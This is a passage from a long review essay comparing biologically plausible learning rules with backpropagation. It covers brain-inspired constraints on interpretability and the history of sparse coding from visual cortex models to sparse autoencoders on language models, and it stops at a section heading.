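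With perfect measurements, a linear classifier identified the learning rule better from a network's weights than from its activity. When Nayebi and colleagues added noise and sampled only some of the units, activity became more reliable. They suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, taken at widely spaced times during learning, may be enough to identify a rule.

The classifiers may do worse on recordings from a real brain. They could only choose among four rules, so they would have misclassified a network trained with any other. None of the four was purely Hebbian, because such rules fail to train networks this deep without a stabilising mechanism. The classifiers also had data from the whole course of learning, while many recordings come from animals that have already learned. Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier study of adult macaques that passively viewed images. Time-averaged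 activity in the macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, was not enough to separate many classes of rule, even when the researchers fixed the architecture of the models.

### Comparing trained networks with recordings from monkeys

Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) had only recordings of this kind, from monkeys that had already learned their tasks, so they asked a more modest question in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* They trained recurrent networks on the same tasks, some by backpropagation through time (BPTT) and others by e-prop, the local rule that keeps an eligibility trace at each synapse. They then measured the Procrustes distance between the networks' activity and the recordings, comparing the rules at equal task accuracy.

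They also varied the scale of the starting weights. For one dataset, in which the monkeys made reaching movements, the distances were:

| Scale of starting weights | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Training brought every network closer to the recordings. The choice of rule changed the distance by at most 0.014, and the starting scale by up to 0.063. An untrained network with a scale of 1.0 was almost as close to the recordings as a trained network with a scale of 0. Without untrained networks as a control, we might credit training with a similarity that comes from the architecture and starting weights. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the initial scale of the output determines whether a network learns in the lazy or the rich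 regime, which could be one reason the starting scale matters so much.

None of the differences between the two rules in the table was statistically significant, but the main comparison used only four random seeds, so this doesn't show that the rules are equivalent. Liu and colleagues also split the recorded neurons from each animal into two groups and measured the distance between them. In a second dataset on reaching, this distance was 0.401. Networks trained with backpropagation through time were about as close to the recordings, at 0.395, but those trained with e-prop were further away, at 0.442. The rules differed by only 0.005 and 0.006 in the other two datasets, but this close agreement may not extend to every recording.

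A plausible reason for the agreement is that we can think of e-prop as backpropagation through time with smaller steps and some approximation error. E-prop's networks did resemble those of backpropagation through time more closely when the latter used smaller steps. Node perturbation and evolutionary strategies, two older methods that learn by trying random changes and measuring whether they help, produced networks farther from the recordings at the same task accuracy. So Procrustes distance can detect some differences between learning methods, even if it can't separate two rules with such similar updates.

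### A result that changed with the analysis

A series of papers by Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, shows how easily an analysis can create an apparent difference between learning rules. Leutenegger has published several corrections to these papers. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) trained a small convolutional network on 32×32-pixel images, using backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or STDP. It used an untrained network as the control and ran five random seeds per condition.

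The brain data came from THINGS, a public dataset of fMRI recordings from three people who viewed photographs of objects. Leutenegger used RSA on 720 of these photographs to compare the first layer with primary visual cortex (V1) and the third layer with LOC, a region that responds to objects.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | V1 score, original | V1 score, repaired | LOC score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
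| Untrained | 10.0 | 0.053 | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| STDP | 57.4 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The scores are tiny partly because the fMRI responses are noisy, as each person saw each photograph only once. When Leutenegger compared each person's V1 distances with the average of the other two people's, the score was only 0.051.

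In the original analysis, networks trained with predictive coding and STDP stayed much closer to V1 than those trained with backpropagation. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, took a similar pattern as evidence that local rules preserve brain-like structure and that backpropagation's global error signals erase it. The local rules' advantage turned out to come from a software defect.

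All the networks used *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's activity by its mean and variance. These should come from the current batch of images during training and from stored averages during testing. The code for predictive coding and STDP kept using the mean and variance of each batch of photographs during testing, which removed the drift in activity that the study was meant to measure. With this error fixed, predictive coding lost 0.040 of its similarity to V1 over training, compared with 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for STDP.

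Even the repaired ranking is weak evidence about the rules. In the predictive coding network, training moved the first layer's weights by only about 2 per cent of their initial size and didn't update the third layer at all. Leutenegger suspects that the changing normalisation statistics, rather than the learning rule, caused the loss of similarity, but hasn't tested this directly. The feedback alignment and STDP networks also started with weights about 2.4 times larger than those of the others, so the untrained network is not a matched control for them. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Leutenegger did not compare the rules at equal accuracy.

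The untrained network still had the highest V1 score after the repair, but this result was also fragile. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, tested the networks on the photographs at different sizes. At 224 pixels the untrained network led backpropagation by 0.030, but at 32 pixels, the size used in training, it trailed by 0.001. The average brightness of each photograph alone scored 0.054 at V1, matching the untrained network.

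Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced most of the remaining lead to how the earlier analyses had normalised the fMRI responses. The three-image example shows how this can happen. Suppose the four voxels also have fixed responses of 10, 0, 15 and 5 to every image. These carry no information about which image the person saw, but adding them changes the distances in the brain to 0.002 for cat and dog, 0.019 for cat and car, and 0.010 for dog and car. Their order now matches the network's, and the RSA score rises from 0.5 to 1. Subtracting each voxel's average over the three images removes the fixed responses and returns the score to 0.5.

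The earlier analyses had normalised each voxel over the whole experiment. However, each person had seen all 720 photographs in a single session, so a response common to that session remained in the data. Leutenegger tried other ways of normalising the responses and repeated the comparison with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has eight people. The untrained network's lead over backpropagation at V1 was:

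| Normalisation of each voxel | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Before downloading the unnormalised Natural Scenes data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would lead on them, which makes the result more convincing than one explained only afterwards. However, 24 of the paper's 88 predictions were not met.

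Across 28 RSA analyses of THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, backpropagation was clearly ahead in 9, and 14 were inconclusive. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with its standard normalisation, backpropagation was clearly ahead in 13 of the 28 analyses and the untrained network in none. Normalisation doesn't fully explain these results, because the untrained network also led in THINGS when Leutenegger used straight-line distance, which a fixed response can't affect. It did not lead on that measure in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

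Leutenegger also used *ridge regression*, which predicts each voxel's response from a weighted combination of the network's units. It fits a separate constant for each voxel, so a fixed response does not affect the result. Backpropagation beat the untrained network in both datasets, and in THINGS it also beat the other three rules. But a simple description of brightness and contrast across each photograph predicted V1 better than any of the networks, which makes it hard to learn much about learning rules from V1. In one comparison on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.417 for this description, 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network.

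The evidence at LOC is more stable. Backpropagation scored above the untrained network under all 36 combinations of settings that Leutenegger tried on THINGS, and clearly in 20 of them. But the original study found no significant difference at LOC between networks trained with different rules, so the evidence suggests that learning matters but doesn't show that one rule produces more brain-like representations than another.

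### What the comparisons can identify

Recordings made during learning offer more chances to tell learning rules apart. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025), Weinan Sun and colleagues recorded neurons in mice learning to tell apart two similar virtual-reality tracks. The activity came to resemble a *state machine*, with a distinct pattern for each situation, even where parts of the tracks looked the same. A Hebbian network reproduced this structure, while standard sequence models trained by gradient descent did not. This is suggestive, but the models also differed in architecture, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. A cleaner test would train the same architecture with both rules and compare each stage of learning with the recordings.

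Similarity scores based only on recordings made after learning can show that training made a network more like the brain, and they can count against a method that gives lower similarity at the same accuracy, but they can't establish which rule the brain uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since several rules may lead to the same final activity. Nayebi and colleagues could identify rules from the course of learning, but they knew which rules were possible and had examples of each. To do the same for an animal, researchers would have to simulate networks with a realistic range of architectures and starting weights, since these can affect the representation more than the rule does. Mark Harnett's laboratory avoided part of this problem by measuring possible teaching signals in dendrites instead of inferring them from the representations they produced.

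## Do constraints taken from the brain make networks easier to interpret?

Besides learning differently, a brain has constraints that an ordinary artificial network lacks. Its connections take up space, its neurons can't fire at negative rates, its activity uses energy, and each cell connects to only a small fraction of the others. Researchers can add any of these constraints to a network and still train it with backpropagation, so we can ask whether a network becomes easier to interpret because of how it learns or because of its constraints. So far, the clearest gains have come from constrained networks trained with backpropagation.

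### Pictures from a local rule

Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, trained a hidden layer with a local rule and competition between units. The unit that responds most strongly to an image moves its weights towards that image, while a runner-up moves its weights away. In its simplest form, the rule is

Δw = η g (v − y w),

where v is the image, y is the unit's response, and g is 1 for the winner, −0.4 for the runner-up and 0 for the rest. If g were equal to y, this would be Oja's rule.

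Suppose two units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image has two pixels with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.6. The first unit wins. With a step size of 0.1, its weights become (1, 0.06), and the runner-up's become (−0.032, 1). The runner-up now has a negative weight on the first pixel, although brightness is never negative. In this way, units also learn where an image should be blank.

Krotov and Hopfield used a local learning rule to train 2,000 hidden units on handwritten digits without labels. They then froze these units and trained the output layer on labelled digits with gradient descent. The test error was 1.52 per cent, about the same as for a network of the same size trained entirely with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 the local rule did worse, with an error of 49.25 per cent compared with 44.74 per cent for backpropagation.

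Many of the locally learned weights look like digits or strokes when plotted as images, while those from backpropagation look speckled. Backpropagation also gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the input images, which are almost always blank, whereas the local rule set these weights to zero.

It is less clear how much such pictures explain. Krotov and Hopfield deny that the network simply matches images to templates. They point to units that respond to a slanted line or a corner, and to one whose activity counts as evidence for a 7 and against a 0. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, say instead that units trained this way store complete images. The network's activation function may make it behave more like a template matcher than its weights suggest. The function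 raises each response to the power 4.5, so a unit with half the response of another has only 4 per cent of its activity, and the best matches dominate. But the output still sums contributions from many units, and a picture of one unit's weights doesn't show how these combine.

*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between understanding a whole model, its components and its training process. Krotov and Hopfield's pictures help us understand the components, and their rule makes the training of the hidden layer fairly easy to follow. Neither explains why the whole network classifies a particular image as a 4.

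### Separating the rule from the constraint

Inoue and colleagues used a different Hebbian rule, in which each unit learns from the part of the image that the layer's activity doesn't yet account for:

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η z<sub>j</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>w<sub>ik</sub>).

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an input and z<sub>j</sub> is the activity of hidden unit j. They also ran a version that set every negative weight to zero after each update, so all connections were excitatory. They compared the rules on handwritten digits, using one hidden layer of 2,000 units and an output layer trained with backpropagation.

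| Rule for the hidden layer | Accuracy, any weights (%) | Accuracy, no negative weights (%) | Zero weights under the constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues | 97.45 | 94.20 | about 90 |
| Krotov and Hopfield | 98.54 | 97.98 | about 67 |
| Backpropagation | 98.26 | 94.47 | about 90 |

Banning negative weights lowered the accuracy of a network trained with backpropagation by 3.8 percentage points. Under the ban, replacing backpropagation in the hidden layer with the new Hebbian rule lowered accuracy by only another 0.3 points. About 90 per cent of the weights were zero with either rule, so sparse weights are not evidence that a network learned by a Hebbian rule. Accuracy fell to 90.8 per cent when the output layer also learned without backpropagation, using a mixture of Hebbian updates and random trial changes.

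Krotov and Hopfield's learning rule lost little accuracy when weights could not be negative, but it depended on a steep activation function. With ReLU instead, Inoue and colleagues reached only 92.6 per cent accuracy using the rule, even when they allowed negative weights.

Inoue and colleagues' units captured the central parts that variants of a digit share, whereas backpropagation strengthened connections at the borders, where one digit differs from another. The researchers attribute backpropagation's small advantage to these borders. If so, the weights that look most like a digit may not be the most useful for telling digits apart. The study measured accuracy, sparsity and robustness, but not whether people could interpret the units better.

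### Making long connections expensive

In a brain, a long connection uses space and energy and delays the signal. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave artificial networks a similar cost. Their *brain-inspired modular training* assigns each unit a position and minimises

prediction error + λ Σ d|w|,

where d is the length of a connection, |w| is the size of its weight, and λ sets how much the wiring matters. In one setting, a connection straight across to the next layer has a length of 0.1, and one that also crosses half the layer's width has a length of 1.1. The same weight therefore costs eleven times as much on the longer connection.

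Backpropagation trains the weights, but it can get stuck while some connections are still long. The program therefore also swaps the positions of two units in a layer if this shortens the wiring. Each unit keeps its connections, so the swap doesn't change the network's output.

In one test, a network with four inputs had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). Only one unit in its third layer remained active, and its activity closely tracked the quantity under the square root. In both cases the structure of the problem was visible in a wiring diagram. The constraints reduced accuracy on digits modestly, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. They raised the error on the distance formula about elevenfold, although the error was still small.

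The diagrams are harder to interpret for less familiar computations. When a network learned addition modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, three modules appeared, and Liu and colleagues compared them to voters in a majority decision. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. If each module could usually produce the right answer by itself, the remaining two should have done much better. It seems more likely that each module supplies information the others lack. The diagram showed which units belonged together, but learning something about how the modules work together required removing them.

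Liu and colleagues studied a network that had learned to combine permutations of four objects. They found that the activity of its nine active input units was not a linear recoding of the 3×3 matrices that mathematicians use to represent these permutations, even though those matrices also have nine entries.

These are toy problems, and Liu and colleagues judged readability largely by looking at the diagrams. The diagrams also depended on the starting weights. In the clock task, randomly changing these weights by about a millionth left the modules mostly in place but led to quite different connections in the later layers.

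### Non-negative activity and the cost of energy

A wiring penalty encourages units that work together to sit close together, but it doesn't directly favour units that each respond to one property. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that two other constraints can favour such units. One is that activity can't be negative, which is separate from the ban on negative weights. The other is a penalty on the energy that activity uses, measured as the average squared activity.

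Suppose two properties of the input, e₁ and e₂, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit that represents e₁ alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. A unit that represents 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a baseline of 1.4, because the mixture can fall to −1.4. Both signals have a variance of 1/3, so the energy is

- single property: 1/3 + 1² = 1.33
- mixture: 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29

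Two single-property units can therefore carry the same information as two mixed ones while using less energy. These constraints can favour one code over a rotated version of it, which maximising information alone could not do.

Their first theorem covers units whose activity is a linear function of independent properties with equal variances and ranges. If the units' total variance is fixed, each unit represents at most one property in the codes that use the least energy.

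The second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the properties and has to reconstruct them. It requires that the properties mix along perpendicular directions of equal strength, that the units' activity is linear in the properties and never negative, and that the total squared size of the read-out weights is fixed. Whittington and colleagues first published a version that left out linearity and required only finite read-out weights. They have since corrected it, because the result fails without the stricter conditions. For example, if the read-out weights could grow freely, the network could keep halving its activity and doubling those weights, so no code would have the lowest energy.

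Whittington and colleagues then trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent properties. With all the constraints in place, each hidden unit responded to one property. Removing any single constraint led to units that responded to several properties, and encouraging sparse activity was not a substitute. When they cubed the inputs to a network with five hidden layers, only the later layers separated the properties. They imposed the constraints mainly as penalties in a loss for the whole network, as one would with backpropagation, so the results support the constraints but are not evidence for a local learning rule.

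The theory also predicts how brains represent space. If objects move between environments, an animal's location and its position relative to an object are independent, so different cells should represent them. If the objects never move, the two are linked and the same cells may represent both. Rodents have grid cells for location and a separate population of object-vector cells for position relative to objects.

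*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) showed that the properties can be dependent, as long as every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs. The mixed unit in the example needs its baseline of 1.4 if e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1 can occur together, however rarely. If the two properties never differed by more than 1, a baseline of 0.8 would be enough, which removes much of the penalty for mixing. Whether units become readable therefore depends partly on the data. Two properties that a person would name separately may share units if some combinations of their values never occur.

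### Few connections

The strongest evidence that a constraint can help people understand a computation comes from language models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into short pieces called tokens and uses *attention heads* to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers updated the weights by backpropagation and, after each update, set all but the largest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

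Gao and colleagues used this sparse wiring to discourage superposition, in which many features share the same units. The wiring resembles the brain's, but imitating the brain was not their motive.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activity. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. When they instead froze the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance dropped sharply.

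The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units or similar components) and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later attends to the position where the first unit is active and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

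A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens therefore gives the same average, 0.1, as a flat list with one in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They also caused errors by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models compute something similar.

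I think these predictions are better evidence of understanding than the digit-like pictures or the wiring diagrams, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But they explain only a small part of the model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and simplifying the circuit left out other components with 1,217 more. Some nodes also respond to several unrelated things.

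*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A weight can still contribute differently to different circuits, so its role in one task may not be its only role.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading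 ones.

They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used small four-layer models, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on large ones.

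### Layers derived from an objective

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, seek interpretability through mathematics rather than biological constraints. They interpret a deep network's layers as successive steps of an algorithm that compresses data or increases the information carried by the data's representation. They derive a "white-box" transformer, CRATE, from such an objective, and each of its operations has a stated purpose.

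One objective of this kind is *rate reduction*. It uses an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a layer's activity at a chosen precision:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + αC),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activity, I is the identity matrix and α is larger for finer precision. The goal is to make R large for all the data together but small within each class. Take two equally common classes whose activity varies along one direction each, with a variance of 1, and let α be 8. If both classes use the same direction, R is 1.58 bits for each class and for the whole, so the difference is zero. If their directions are at right angles, R for the whole rises to 2.32 bits and the difference to 0.74. Maximising the difference therefore gives the classes separate directions.

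This explains the layer's purpose but doesn't determine what its units will respond to. Like mutual information, the difference stays the same if we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, although each unit then responds to both classes. CRATE's objective also rewards sparse activity, which can favour one rotation over another. But the derivation fixes only the form of each layer, and backpropagation sets the weights. Researchers therefore have to test the trained network's units to find out whether people can interpret them more easily.

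## How did sparse coding move from the visual cortex to language models?

Tests of single units are often disappointing because many units, like the polysemantic ones in InceptionV1, respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists have the same trouble with the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in memory and planning. Many of its neurons have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates this with polysemanticity in artificial networks, and Ba, whose group has used sparse autoencoders on brain recordings, also treats the two as one problem.

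Neuroscientists explained the mixing by arguing that it lets a brain compute more, while interpretability researchers argued that it happens because a network has more features to represent than units. This led the interpretability researchers to sparse coding, a 1990s theory of the visual cortex.

### Mixing that helps

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. In recognition blocks it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in recall blocks it looked at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly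 to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after a particular first object.

These neurons mix variables *nonlinearly*, which affects what a readout neuron can compute from them. Suppose a readout neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and we want it to fire only when exactly one of two variables, a and b, is 1 and the other is 0. If its inputs are one cell with activity a and one with activity b, no weights will work. The threshold can't be negative, because the neuron has to stay silent when both variables are 0. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, but then their sum would exceed it too, and the neuron would also fire when both variables are 1. Adding a cell with activity a + b, which mixes linearly, doesn't help, but adding one with activity ab does, since a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and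 0 otherwise.

There are 16 ways to assign "fire" or "stay silent" to the four combinations of a and b. A readout of a and b alone can implement 14 of them, and adding the extra cell makes all 16 possible. Rigotti and colleagues used this kind of count to measure the *dimensionality* of the recorded activity. With 24 conditions there are 2<sup>24</sup> assignments, about 17 million. They estimated that after the second object appeared, a readout of a large enough prefrontal population could implement all of them, whereas a readout of simulated neurons that each encoded one variable could implement fewer than 256. The estimate required more neurons than they had recorded, so they created extra ones by swapping the object labels in the responses of recorded neurons.

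In the recall task, the dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing matters for behaviour, although it is only a correlation. The researchers also added noise that erased each neuron's average preference for one variable, such as the task. A classifier could still decode that variable from the whole population, so a list of each neuron's preferences would not have shown that the population encoded it.

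Neuroscientists disagree about how strong the mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that where researchers have observed mixing, in areas from sensory to motor, it is almost always nonlinear to some degree. They also propose that mixing has a different benefit, helping unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. Both papers could be right, since Johnston and colleagues claim only some degree of nonlinearity, but the computational advantage depends on how strong and varied the mixing is.

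### More features than units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The loss gave some features more weight than others. When all the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than there are units, by using overlapping directions, is called *superposition*.

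The drawback is *interference*. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove this false signal as long as few features are active together. If each of the five features is independently active a tenth of the time, 92 per cent of inputs contain at most one active feature, so interference rarely causes errors.

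The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a large layer could in principle hold many more features than it has units. Each unit would then respond to many features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would generalise from their toy models to real networks.

A polysemantic unit is not enough to show superposition. If a network with two units represents two features along directions rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes, both units respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own unit. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also cites a proof that random starting weights can make features share a unit even when units outnumber features.

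### Telling them apart

Nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions in the activity, while superposition fits more features into the dimensions available. The most direct evidence for superposition would therefore be finding more features than dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues had 24 conditions and 237 neurons, so their results can be explained without superposition. But they counted only the variables they controlled, and the same neurons may represent many others.

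Another test is whether responses add up. In superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it, the activity for two features together is the sum of the activity for each alone. A cell with activity ab breaks this rule, because it responds to the pair but to neither variable alone. In an artificial network, one would have to apply the test before the ReLU, since a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) also gives ab. One can also count ab as a third feature, which makes the representation additive again. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

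A third test is whether a simple readout of one feature gets worse as more features become active. Superposition predicts that it will, because interference grows with the number of features active at once. Nonlinear mixing in a large enough population does not predict this. I know of no single dataset, from a brain or a network, that settles the question by all three tests, and a system could use both superposition and nonlinear mixing.

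### A sparse code for photographs

If features outnumber dimensions, recovering them requires an extra assumption, usually that few are active at a time. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had already turned this assumption into an algorithm to explain the edge-detecting simple cells of the primary visual cortex. They conjectured that any one photograph contains only a few of the many structures that photographs can contain.

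They described an image patch I as a sum of patterns φ<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by a coefficient a<sub>i</sub>, and looked for patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> S(a<sub>i</sub>).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second penalises codes that spread activity over many coefficients, and λ sets its weight. One choice for S is log(1 + a²), which sums to 0.69 for the coefficients 1 and 0, and to 0.81 for 0.71 and 0.71, which have the same total squared activity.

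For each image, the patterns stay fixed while the coefficients settle. Up to scaling constants, they follow

da<sub>i</sub>/dt = b<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>j</sub> − λS′(a<sub>i</sub>),

where b<sub>i</sub> measures how well pattern i matches the image and C<sub>ij</sub> how much patterns i and j overlap. A good match raises a coefficient, and other active patterns that overlap with it push it down, so patterns compete to explain the same part of the image. Once the coefficients have settled, each pattern takes a small step down the slope of E:

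Δφ<sub>i</sub> = η a<sub>i</sub> (I − Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>φ<sub>j</sub>), averaged over many images.

This has the same form as Inoue and colleagues' Hebbian rule, and moves an active pattern towards whatever the current description leaves out.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. Most of the patterns developed short stripes confined to a small area, with positions, orientations and scales that varied from pattern to pattern. On average, each striped area was 1.3 times as long as it was wide and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 2 times and 1.5 octaves for simple cells. The principal components of image patches spread over the whole patch, and most look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. When Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm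 on artificial images made from known sparse components, it recovered those components.

Sparse coding was a theory of what the cortex achieves, and it was tested by comparing a model trained without brain data to the known properties of simple cells. The model matched these cells, but Olshausen and Field noted that it did not yet explain cells that prefer one direction of motion, or the more complex responses at later stages of vision. Independent component analysis learns similar filters, so the match also doesn't show that the cortex uses sparse coding in particular.

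Sparse coding can use more patterns than the input has dimensions, a case that particularly interested Olshausen and Field (1997) in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. The patterns then overlap, so many different sets of coefficients reproduce the same image, and the sparsity penalty determines which set is used. Superposition poses the same problem, with a layer's activity in place of the image.

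### One pass instead of many steps

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, whose directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the layer's activity onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0.

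Now suppose the first two features are both active at strength 1. The projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU each active feature appears at half its true strength. Iterative inference corrects this interference by repeatedly setting each active feature's coefficient to its projection plus half of the other's coefficient. Starting from zero, both coefficients go to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approach 1. A small sparsity penalty would leave them slightly below 1.

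This requires coefficients to be non-negative. Olshausen and Field's method allowed negative coefficients, so it could describe the same activity more sparsely with a single coefficient of −1 on the third direction. If all three features are active at strength 1, they cancel and the layer's activity is zero, so no method can detect them from that activity.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) keeps Olshausen and Field's objective but replaces the settling process with a single calculation. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

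- encoder: f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)
- decoder: x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

Here x is the layer's activity, and f holds the activity of the SAE's hidden units, called *latents*. The function σ keeps the latents non-negative and mostly zero. The columns of W<sub>dec</sub> are the feature directions, which correspond to the patterns φ, and together they form a *dictionary*. Backpropagation trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times a sparsity penalty.

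The encoder saves a lot of computation. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on 300 million tokens, and the settling process would have had to run separately on each one. But the encoder also produces the error in the two-feature case, which no other encoder weights can fix. The first latent should equal 1 whether the first feature is active alone, with the second or with the third, so its weights must give zero for the second and third directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so those weights also give zero for the first. In a large layer the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which makes the errors smaller, so one pass can still be useful.

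The penalty also has side effects. Early SAEs penalized the sum of the latents' activity. With a λ of 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent of only 0.9, because reducing the latent from 1 to 0.9 lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one, for the same reason that Whittington and colleagues had to limit the size of their read-out weights. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) redesigned the encoder to reduce such side effects. *TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

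The purpose of sparse coding changed along with the method. Olshausen and Field used it as a hypothesis about the brain and compared its output with real cells. Interpretability researchers use it as a tool to analyze a network's activity, and they have no separate list of true features to check the results against.

### The first results on language models

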